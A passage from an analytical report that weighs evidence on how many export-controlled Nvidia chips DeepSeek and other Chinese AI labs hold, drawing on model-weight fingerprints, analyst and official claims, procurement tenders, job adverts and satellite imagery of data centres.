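The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. A Chinese lab might have used smuggled Blackwells in China or lawfully rented Blackwells in a country such as Malaysia, a possibility Fernholz also raises in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. DePue's results are therefore evidence about a lab's access to chips and can't be used to add chips to its holdings. DePue wrote that they do not establish whether anyone had violated export controls.

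### Who has checked the results

According to Soha, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently verified his findings, but he didn't name the researchers. Both companies compete with the Chinese labs, and one of them is DePue's former employer, so endorsements from named researchers with no stake would be stronger evidence.

Press accounts differ on how much material DePue has released. Soha reports that his code is public, while Kasanmascheff writes that he provides the scripts, samples of weights and test results to reviewers on request. Both could be true of different parts of the material. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by the outlet New Runtime, which found that the public code covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. At that point, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

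The missing data matters most for V4-Pro because it is the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and because DePue did not confirm its match on a physical chip and could not rule out AMD. The evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells at all comes mainly from V4-Flash.

The V4-Flash result is probably right. The weights are public, and anyone who can briefly rent a B300 can test whether DePue's seed reproduces them, so a fabricated bit-for-bit match or a gross error would likely be exposed. The Vanguard found no comment from any of the four companies.

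### Estimating the number of Blackwells

A model initialised on a single B300 would carry the same pattern as one initialised on thousands. DePue therefore took Blackwell as the chip type and estimated the number of chips from each model's size and training data.

For V4-Flash, DePue estimated 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips running for six to eight weeks at 35% of their rated speed. According to the Russian report, he also estimated 3,000 chips for V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3, and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. That would leave 3,000 to 3,500 for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash combined, if they are the other two. Mahadik adds that DePue assumed training runs of two to three months for both V4-Pro and K3.

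DePue's figures are somewhat higher than those from the six-operation rule. For V4-Flash, he gives 1,000 chips for eight weeks or 1,500 for six, which is 1.3 to 1.5 million chip-hours. The rule gives 2 million H800-hours for pre-training, equal to about 870,000 B200-hours at the same utilisation. DePue may have allowed for the later stages of training and other work that the rule leaves out.

DePue also had to assume how long the run lasted and what share of their rated speed the chips reached. His central estimate for V4-Flash is 1,250 chips running for seven weeks. If the run took 14 weeks, 625 chips could have done the same work. If it took four weeks and the chips reached only 20% of their rated speed, DeepSeek would have needed about 3,800. DePue's wider range is 250 to 4,500 chips. He and his colleagues wrote that they are not confident in their chip counts.

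The cost estimates are therefore uncertain too. DePue assumed a price of about $70,000 per chip, based on a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwells installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the chips for V4-Pro would cost $210 million and those for K3 $315 million. A lab that rented its chips would have paid far less for the weeks it used them, and a lab that bought smuggled ones might have paid more.

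Unemployment Labs also wrote that the labs' total spending on export-controlled chips is "likely in the billions of dollars". This could be true, but the weights provide no evidence for it, and the estimate depends on a guess about how much other hardware the labs have.

The estimates for DeepSeek's two V4 models add up to 4,000 to 4,500 Blackwells. Adding them makes sense because the models match different types of chip. If both had matched the same type, DeepSeek could have trained one after the other on the same cluster. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the total is 10,000 to 11,000 H100e, roughly twice the 5,400 that DeepSeek's papers account for by early 2025.

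The total for the older chips is more reliable, because DeepSeek described those chips itself. The Blackwell count could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, a December 2025 story based on other evidence, gives a figure of the same order of magnitude, "several thousand" Blackwells, although Kasanmascheff reports the story's figure as about 2,000.

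## Claims by analysts, executives and officials about DeepSeek

The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips is older than the excitement about its models. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, posted in November 2024 that the lab had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", according to the technology newsletter Stratechery. DeepSeek released V3 a month later, so Patel can't have come up with the number to explain away V3's low training cost.

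Patel's phrase could mean anything from 7,500 to 50,000 H100e, depending on how many of the Hoppers were H20s. Patel also gives no hint of how he knew in the words Stratechery quotes.

### How "Hopper" became "H100"

On 23 January 2025, CNBC interviewed Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Newsio (2025), which reposted CNBC's article, reports that Wang believed China had significantly more H100s than people might think. Zafar, in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, quotes Wang's "understanding" that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s", which he said the lab couldn't talk about because of US export controls.

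This accusation is much more serious than Patel's. Nvidia could not legally sell the H100 to China, so smugglers would have had to bring in all 50,000. By contrast, DeepSeek could have bought most or all of a mixed Hopper fleet legally.

Wang did not say where his understanding came from. Stratechery guessed that he was referring to Patel's post, and *DeepSeek*, a report by the German technology outlet Heise, also suggested that he might have confused Hopper with H100. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Patel said that people in the United States use the two names synonymously because the Hopper versions made for China are not sold there.

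Dario Amodei, who heads the American lab Anthropic, made the same mistake when he said "50,000 H100's" in some interviews. He corrected it in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, explaining that he had assumed "Hopper" meant the H100. In the essay, he wrote that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips and that "we can't be certain it is true".

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to Wang's claim but offered no evidence. Sherwood News, which reported the exchange, judged that most of the suspicions about DeepSeek appeared to be speculation.

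Nvidia, by contrast, said DeepSeek's advance complied fully with US export restrictions. Saleem, in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*, described the statement as an endorsement of DeepSeek's efforts. But Nvidia was commenting on the lab's AI advance and did not list the lab's chips. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 lawful H800s while using smuggled H100s for something else, and Nvidia might not have known.

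### SemiAnalysis's breakdown

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis published a fuller account, *DeepSeek Debates*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but said others were wrong to claim that these were 50,000 H100s. They believed the lab had about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, along with "orders for many more H20's".

They also wrote that DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded the lab in May 2023 and funded it. The chips were in more than one location, and the two organisations used them for trading, serving users, research and training. The 50,000 figure therefore covers chips shared by both organisations, and DeepSeek's researchers would have had only some of them at any time.

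The H800s and H100s add up to 20,000, so the other 30,000 chips needed to reach 50,000 must be H20s. Heise gives the same H20 figure in its summary of SemiAnalysis's work, and adds High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s for a total of 60,000. But Patel and colleagues described H20s as on order, so their 50,000 probably includes chips that DeepSeek did not yet have. "Many more" could also mean that some H20s had arrived and others were to follow.

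Other writers resolved this ambiguity in opposite ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, left out the H20s and attributed a figure of at least 20,000 Hoppers to Patel. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported that the company "has a fleet of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs", which counts GPUs on order as holdings. Patel himself was less precise in the podcast interview, saying that no exact count was public and that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had "closer to 50,000 GPUs", without specifying whether this included the A100s.

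With 30,000 H20s, SemiAnalysis's breakdown converts as follows:

| Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H800 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 H100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 H20 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | | 24,500 |

A fleet of 24,500 H100e is about half of the 50,000 H100e that Wang's claim implies. Amodei's correction changes his comparison with American companies, although he wrote that it "doesn't change the situation much". He estimated that xAI's Colossus cluster was two to three times as large as DeepSeek's fleet. Colossus had 100,000 H100s, according to Fortune (2025), which makes it about four times as large as 24,500 H100e. Fortune considered only the A100s and H800s that DeepSeek had acknowledged, and concluded that they had "orders of magnitude" less processing power than American companies typically use. Colossus was about 19 times as large as the fleet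 DeepSeek disclosed.

The H20s make up 60% of the chips in the table but only 18% of the H100e. If they had not arrived, DeepSeek would have had far fewer chips, but the size of the model it could train would have changed little. It could also have served far fewer users, because the H20 is about as good as the H100 at running a finished model. If the H20s had arrived, treating the 50,000 Hoppers as 50,000 H100s would be roughly accurate for estimating how many users DeepSeek could serve.

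There is some reason to doubt that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s. When it described its service to users in late February 2025, the machines it counted contained H800s. A lab with that many H20s would have had good reason to serve users with them and keep the H800s for training. However, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had benefited from the H20's memory when running models, so it may have had some.

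### What SemiAnalysis's estimate is based on

Patel and colleagues introduced their chip counts with "we believe" and referred readers to their Accelerator Model, a data product, for the detailed analysis. In the podcast, Patel attributed the 50,000 figure to "some of the research that we've found". A firm that tracks chip production and server orders may well have good information about a large buyer, but outsiders without the underlying data can only test whether the numbers are plausible.

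Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in the previous nine months, according to Patel and colleagues, so an order of 30,000 would have been about 3% of that output. CSET considers it "entirely plausible" that DeepSeek also bought 10,000 H800s before the US banned their sale to China in October 2023. Patel said that DeepSeek bought the 2,048 H800s it used for V3 in late 2023.

SemiAnalysis also cited DeepSeek's job advertisements, which boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on their use. Recruiters have a reason to exaggerate, and the roughly 12,000 chips DeepSeek has described publicly nearly fit that description.

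DeepSeek did not disclose in its original R1 paper how much computing power the training had taken. Patel and colleagues also argued that this omission was deliberate, because the number would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its "narrative" suggested. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that the two main stages had used only 512 H800s each. If this is right, the missing number would not have revealed a larger fleet. Amodei was closer when he wrote that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap.

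Because this argument fails, what DeepSeek left out is weaker evidence of a large fleet, though the estimate of 50,000 could still be right.

Patel also compared DeepSeek with Meta, which had disclosed buying more than 400,000 GPUs but trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, about 4% of that total. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would likewise be about 4% of 50,000, so using such a small share for one run isn't strange in itself. But Meta needs most of its GPUs for other work, such as choosing which videos to show on Instagram. DeepSeek had no service of that size before January 2025, though High-Flyer's trading would have used some of the chips.

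DeepSeek could also have used a larger fleet for research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who joined Patel in the interview, said that labs normally spend two to four times as much computing power on experiments for a notable model as on the final training run. For V3, that would bring the total to between 8.4 and 13.9 million GPU-hours, including the final run. The V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s could provide 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year. Even at the top of Lambert's range, then, V3 would not have required a larger cluster, let alone a fleet of 50,000. DeepSeek would have needed the additional chips for other models, for users or for trading.

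### The $1.6 billion estimate

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. It also wrote that the company had certainly invested more than $500 million in GPUs over its history.

SemiAnalysis appears to have calculated the $1.6 billion cost from its chip count, so the figure is not independent evidence for the number of chips. Heise describes it as the cost of the servers required for all 60,000 GPUs, which comes to about $27,000 per chip. Any reason to doubt that the 30,000 H20s had arrived is therefore also a reason to doubt that DeepSeek had already paid for all of the servers. Accounts or invoices from High-Flyer would be independent evidence, but nobody cites any.

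Other estimates were lower. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and CSET wrote that DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion on its chips and earlier research. These figures cover chips or total spending, while SemiAnalysis priced complete servers, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict.

None of these claims conflicts with DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, which covers only one training run at an assumed rental price. SemiAnalysis estimated what it would cost to buy every server the group had or had ordered, including those that High-Flyer used for trading. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but not of DeepSeek's paper, which stated the figure's limits.

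### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives, published a report whose title accused DeepSeek of subverting US export controls. The committee announced the findings in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, quotes the report's main statement about the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet, which is that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export".

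"Reportedly" suggests that the committee took the number from earlier reports. SemiAnalysis may well have been the source, so this statement does not amount to official confirmation of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

The word "currently" in the committee's statement matters even more, because by 16 April 2025 US rules restricted every type of chip that SemiAnalysis had attributed to DeepSeek. The government had told Nvidia only a week earlier that the H20 now needed a licence. The statement could therefore be true even if DeepSeek had bought all its chips legally. It would be evidence of smuggling only if it referred to chips that were already restricted when DeepSeek acquired them.

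The committee also sent Nvidia a letter demanding to know how its chips came to power DeepSeek's models, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Nvidia responded on X that it follows the government's rules. In a later letter, the House Select Committee on China drew on Nvidia's records to argue that the company's support had allowed DeepSeek to "dramatically improve R1". Such support can help a lab get more work out of each chip, but it is not evidence of how many chips the lab has.

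### What remains of the disagreement

The figures for DeepSeek differ in what they count, which chips they include and whether the chips had arrived:

| Claim | Date | Run or fleet | Lab or group | Chip type | Delivered or ordered | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | One run | Lab | H800 | Delivered | 2,048 |
| 12,224 (total from DeepSeek's papers) | By February 2025 | Part of fleet | Group | A100, H800 | Delivered | 5,400 |
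| Over 50,000 (Patel, in Stratechery) | November 2024 | Fleet | Not stated | Hopper | Not stated | 7,500 to 50,000 |
| 50,000 (Wang, in Zafar) | January 2025 | Fleet | Lab | H100 | Delivered | 50,000 |
| 50,000 (Patel and colleagues) | January 2025 | Fleet | Group | H800, H100, H20 | H20s at least partly on order | 24,500 |
| 60,000 (Heise) | Early 2025 | Fleet | Group | A100, H800, H100, H20 | Not distinguished | 27,700 |
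| At least 20,000 (CSET) | February 2025 | Fleet, without H20s | Lab | H800, H100 | Delivered | 20,000 |
| Tens of thousands (House report, in ML Strategies) | April 2025 | Fleet | Lab | Restricted Nvidia chips | Not stated | Unknown |

The fairest comparison is between the 12,224 chips in DeepSeek's own papers and the 60,000 in Heise's summary of SemiAnalysis, since both include the A100s and neither is limited to one training run. The second figure is about five times the first, whether measured in chips or in H100e. Comparing 50,000 with 2,048 gives a ratio of 24.

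The two totals still differ by about 22,300 H100e. H100s that DeepSeek has never mentioned account for 10,000 of the difference, H800s beyond the 2,224 it used to serve users at peak load account for 7,800, and H20s account for the remaining 4,500.

DeepSeek's papers do not contradict SemiAnalysis, so the remaining question is whether the undisclosed chips existed. Most of the sources that cited 50,000 or a similar number add little evidence because they repeat the same estimate. CSET, Heise and Tom's Hardware all credit Patel or his firm, and Amodei credits SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips. Wang might have had his own source, but his number is so close to Patel's that he seems more likely to have misremembered Patel's post.

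The additional H800s are the easiest to accept, because High-Flyer had the money and DeepSeek could buy the chips legally for about a year. DeepSeek presumably had H800s for research besides the ones that served users. The total of 10,000 is less certain.

The claim that DeepSeek had H100s is the hardest to accept, because DeepSeek could only have obtained them through smuggling. Stratechery argued that DeepSeek's engineering for V3 made sense only for a lab limited to H800s. DeepSeek had set aside 20 of the 132 processors on each chip to manage communication with other chips, and had programmed them in a low-level language. Stratechery wrote that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped much of this work.

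This is good evidence about the chips that trained V3, but weaker evidence about the rest of DeepSeek's fleet. Patel believed that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s elsewhere, but he also said that it had trained V3 on chips shipped to China legally. If the H100s were spread across several sites, or arrived after DeepSeek had designed V3, they would have been little use for training it. A lab with smuggled chips would also have a reason not to use them for a run it planned to describe in a paper.

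Excluding H100s and H20s, SemiAnalysis's figures come to 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s, or 13,200 H100e. This is a reasonable cautious estimate of the group's fleet in January 2025. It excludes smuggled chips and undelivered orders, but still depends on SemiAnalysis for most of the H800s.

### Claims about Blackwells from unnamed sources

By the end of 2025, the argument had moved to newer chips. That December, The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. At 2.5 H100e each, about 2,200 Blackwells provide as much computing power as all the A100s and H800s mentioned in DeepSeek's papers.

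On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably at the lab's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but declined to say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Reuters gave no estimate of the number of chips.

The location is the most important part of the official's claim. If DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, somebody must have smuggled them in, and they would probably count towards the lab's holdings. Renting Blackwells abroad could have been lawful, and those chips would count only towards the compute the lab could access.

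Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, and neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department responded to its requests. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the US for "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology, but did not say whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek did not deny the official's claim, but it rarely discusses its hardware outside its papers, so its silence is not an admission.

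The White House made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI in 2026. Will DePue's later analysis of the model weights supports the claim that both labs used Blackwells, but not the claim of smuggling.

### Weighing claims without their evidence

When a source withholds the basis for a claim, readers can still check the claim against later evidence. The official who spoke to Reuters was fairly accurate. About nine months later, DePue found the pattern of a Blackwell chip in both of DeepSeek's V4 models. The official had also said that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces of its American chips, but these traces remained. DeepSeek may not have known about them, or the official may have been thinking of other indicators.

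Being right about the type of chip makes the official somewhat more credible on the location. But the government could have learned of the two in different ways. Satellite images would be of limited help in checking the location, because several thousand Blackwells, at around 1,000 watts each, need only several megawatts. DeepSeek could keep them in a small part of a much larger data centre.

A second report adds to the evidence only if it has a different source. The Information's story appeared more than two months before the official spoke to Reuters. The official might have had separate intelligence, or might have been repeating what The Information's sources had already told others in Washington. Since it is unclear which, it is safer to treat the two reports as less than two independent confirmations.

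It also helps to ask what a source would gain from being believed. The official spoke while Washington was debating whether to let Chinese companies buy H200s, and declined to say how the news would affect DeepSeek's chances of getting them. Saif Khan, a former official in the Biden White House, told Reuters that China's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short of chips it was, and that H200s would be a "lifeline". David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from trying to catch up.

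Commercial interests mattered in the earlier dispute too. Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips to China, so it had a strong reason to describe DeepSeek's work as lawful. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of who has which chips, so an exclusive figure for such a widely discussed lab was good publicity, although its customers would also hold a bad mistake against it. DeepSeek's American competitors could more comfortably attribute V3 and R1 to a large hidden stock of chips than to better engineering. Wang, who called the competition with China an "AI war", was selling data to companies competing in it.

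Amodei had a commercial interest as the head of a competing lab and was also campaigning for stricter export controls, but it is hard to tell which estimate of DeepSeek's chips would have suited him better. He argued that DeepSeek's mix of H100s, H800s and H20s showed that the controls were working, since the lab would otherwise have had only H100s. If DeepSeek had turned out to have 50,000 smuggled H100s, he could have argued for stricter enforcement.

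## Procurement tenders, project filings and job postings

Chinese universities, institutes, military units and local governments publish tenders for what they want to buy, and some ask for chips that the United States bars from China. Anyone who reads Chinese can look up these tenders, whereas readers can't check what an unnamed official knows. The tenders are good evidence that the barred chips are on sale in China, but they are much less useful for counting them.

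### What the records contain

Chinese public bodies generally have to invite bids for large purchases and publish the outcome. A buyer may announce a planned purchase, then issue a tender with detailed specifications, then publish a notice naming the winner. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) collects examples from 2024. That April, the Guangdong Institute of Intelligent Science and Technology awarded a contract for ten H100s to Shenzhen Junzheng Technology. In July, the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission announced plans to buy servers with four H100s. A Tsinghua University notice for H800s listed the project number, the winning bidder, the memory of each card and a delivery deadline of ten working days after signing.

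Buyers can be this open because buying and selling the chips is not illegal in mainland China, according to *Tech war*, an April 2024 Reuters story in the South China Morning Post.

Investigators collect the notices in bulk and search them for the names of restricted chips. For a New York Times article in August 2024, C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

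Searching for chip names will miss some purchases. For *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen and found American chips frequently disguised inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Other buyers name a permitted chip but describe a better one. Henan University of Economics and Law, for example, listed the H20 but specified performance far beyond what an H20 can deliver, according to the website Live in the Future. Investigators also have to compare the specifications in a notice with those of known chips.

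A company that wants to build a data centre applies to the local government for approval, and its application may describe the chips it plans to install. Some official documents give only the total computing power, which can be ambiguous. According to Chinese government statements, an existing data centre in Xinjiang has 24,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* equates this with about 12,000 H100s, which is right if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic. If it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the data centre would need about 24,000.

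### The 56 chips that C4ADS found

C4ADS (2026) returned to procurement records in *Covert Compute*, a September report that also traces shipments through Southeast Asia. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

An earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives the sum as 11,942,350 yuan. That is about 213,000 yuan, or $30,000, per chip, a plausible price. Buyers often hid the chips inside large orders for many products, and sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

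The fact sheet's four examples show how hard it is to count chips from tenders. A state-owned telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s. Peking University's Health Science Centre awarded a contract for Nvidia networking equipment, Dell storage and a Huawei server, with no AI chips listed. The fact sheet lists only a "facial recognition server" for Minzu University of China. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s but had not yet awarded the contract. If C4ADS counted chips like those two A800s, some of the 56 had been requested but not yet bought.

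C4ADS nevertheless believes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it examined only about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS's 2024 investigation, which covered several years of records, had found $6.48 million worth. At $30,000 each, that would be a little over 200 chips, which together with the 56 would fill about 35 servers.

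Other searches have also found mostly small purchases. Reuters' *How Chinese are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* (2025), based on more than 100 tenders and academic papers, describes tenders by an AI institute in Hefei and a military medical university for eight H200s each. *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers with restricted AI chips* (Baptista, 2026) reports that four universities bought such servers over the previous year, though it was unclear how the suppliers had obtained the servers.

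In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, Cheung concludes from procurement records that US controls imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026. Small orders may indicate that chips are scarce, but a university department rarely needs thousands of chips, so its orders would probably be small even if chips were plentiful.

### Plans for 115,000 chips

Project approvals contain far larger numbers. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* reported that firms aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 such projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

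The plans called for H100s and H200s in more than 14,000 servers, which fits the usual eight chips per server. About 70% of the computing power would go to a single site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, for which the US had granted no licences. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. People familiar with US investigations told its reporters that they knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 to one place. *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, cites two senior Biden administration officials who believed that there were around 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China. If they were right, the plans required more than four times as many banned chips as the country had.

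The officials' figure was probably much too low. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in around 140,000 US-made chips in 2024 alone, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the low end of its range at 290,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which would be 116,000 chips even if all were B200s. China may therefore have had enough restricted chips for these projects, but nobody has shown that the chips went to Xinjiang or Qinghai.

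Some plans also contain inconsistent numbers. In June 2025, Urumqi Jiangsuan issued a tender for a 20,000-petaflop centre in Xinjiang with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Reuters. With eight chips per server, the Ascends alone would provide about 27,000 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, and the H200s another 8,000. The servers may hold fewer chips than usual, or the company may not have worked out the design in detail.

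### Planned, tendered, awarded, delivered

A chip in a public document may be anywhere between an idea and a working machine:

| Stage | Example | Chips | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | A project by the company Nyocor in western China | 5,000 H100s | Whether the company will find the chips |
| Tendered | A firm owned by Binhai county, July 2025 | 384 H200s | Whether any supplier can provide them |
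| Awarded | The telecommunications institute in C4ADS's fact sheet | 4 A100s | Whether they arrived, and from where |
| In use | A paper by researchers at four Chinese institutions, November 2025 | 4 H200s | Who owns them |

Asia Business Daily claimed in a headline that China "secures" 115,000 chips, mistaking the first stage for the last. Even Nyocor planned to install its chips in phases, starting with 2,000.

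An award notice is stronger evidence than a tender because it names the supplier that won the contract. An award for a restricted chip does not prove recent smuggling, however, because the supplier may be selling stock from before the US tightened its rules. In April 2024, Reuters reported that 11 little-known Chinese retailers had fulfilled tenders for such chips, but it could not determine whether they had used older stock.

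The records are even less conclusive about military purchases. Costello's title describes the army as having "continued procuring" Nvidia chips, and WireScreen found 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025. But The Wire China notes that the records do not show whether the restricted chips ever reached the military. McFaul and Bresnick similarly write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they cannot assess the scale of the military's use of American chips from procurement documents.

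One project may appear in an approval, a tender and an award, so adding up the chips listed at each stage can count the same chips several times. Rental contracts can also cause double counting, because the operator may already have listed the chips in its own filing. They can also be hard to convert into a number of chips. Burgiss describes a two-year contract in which a university bought 43 "unit months" on H800s, which averages fewer than two chips if a unit is one chip, or about 14 if it is an eight-chip server.

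### Why private labs hardly appear

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance are private-sector companies, so they can negotiate directly with suppliers and do not have to publish tenders or awards. A search of public procurement records could therefore miss an order for 50,000 chips from any of them.

Chinese AI labs' suppliers sometimes have to disclose more than the labs do. In October 2025, Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology filed a plan to deploy 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms group, by March 2026. With eight chips each, the servers would contain 1,024 H200s. The project's budget of 307 million yuan comes to about $43,000 per chip, which seems reasonable if it includes the rest of the equipment. China Unicom might rent the chips to a private lab, but the lab's name would not necessarily appear in any public filing.

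DeepSeek usually appears in military procurement records because a unit wants to use its models, and such requests are not evidence about the lab's own chips. McFaul and Bresnick found requests to use DeepSeek models for translation, drone control and propaganda, among other uses.

Bloomberg wrote that the largest site among the data centres in the west could be used to train models "like those of" DeepSeek. Asia Business Daily retold this as an expectation that start-ups such as DeepSeek would use the data centres. An analyst relying on the retelling might wrongly count some of the 115,000 chips as DeepSeek's.

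### What job postings can reveal

Private labs do have to advertise for staff. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), ByteDance and Alibaba. Some of the skills in these adverts apply only to one company's chips. ByteDance, for instance, wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia chips. An advert that required CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, would suggest that the lab uses Huawei's Ascend chips.

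Wu and colleagues call the CUDA advert a "smoking gun" for ByteDance's use of Nvidia chips to run its models. In another advert, ByteDance gave priority to applicants who knew Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese maker. That advert is weaker evidence of what ByteDance has installed, because a company might hire someone to test chips that it never buys in large numbers. Adverts collected over several months might show a change of supplier, but this study's come from a single month.

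Job adverts rarely help in estimating how many chips a lab has, since a few engineers can write software for a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The DeepSeek adverts that SemiAnalysis cited are an exception, but they give only a vague indication of the number.

Job adverts for data-centre staff can reveal a data centre's location. In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised several senior positions in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). In *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, Xu (2026) wrote that he had assumed the lab's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. In August, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* described a notice on DeepSeek's website seeking engineers to build large data centres, with positions in all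 three cities.

DeepSeek's interest in Ulanqab is therefore well established and fits the US official's claim in February that the lab had a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The adverts are less clear about whether the data centre already existed. CnTechPost wrote that DeepSeek was planning to build one, while Wu and colleagues found an advert for someone to help operate one. None of these accounts mentions Blackwells.

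The adverts also don't show how big the site is. According to TechNode, they refer to facilities ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. At around 1,000 watts per chip, not counting cooling and other equipment, that would power roughly 1,000 to 1 million chips.

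## Satellite images and power estimates of data centres in China

DeepSeek's job adverts point to a data centre in Ulanqab but leave its size uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Satellite images can narrow that range a great deal once the data centre is built. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is usually on the roof or beside the building, where it can be counted in a sharp enough image.

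Epoch AI has used satellite images to estimate the computing power of several sites in China. Its figures for electrical power are fairly reliable, but its chip counts are less so, and the name of the lab using the chips is sometimes a guess.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news and social media, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If the analysts know only the city or county, they may search free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites for cleared land and large new roofs. An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. (Chinese substations often sit inside a building, but the cables coming out still show.)

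The analysts then buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling units and their fans. They have modelled how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

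The next step gives the IT power, which is the electricity available to the servers and network:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. IT power excludes the electricity used for cooling, so a site's total demand is higher, by 20% to 40% on Epoch AI's usual assumptions.

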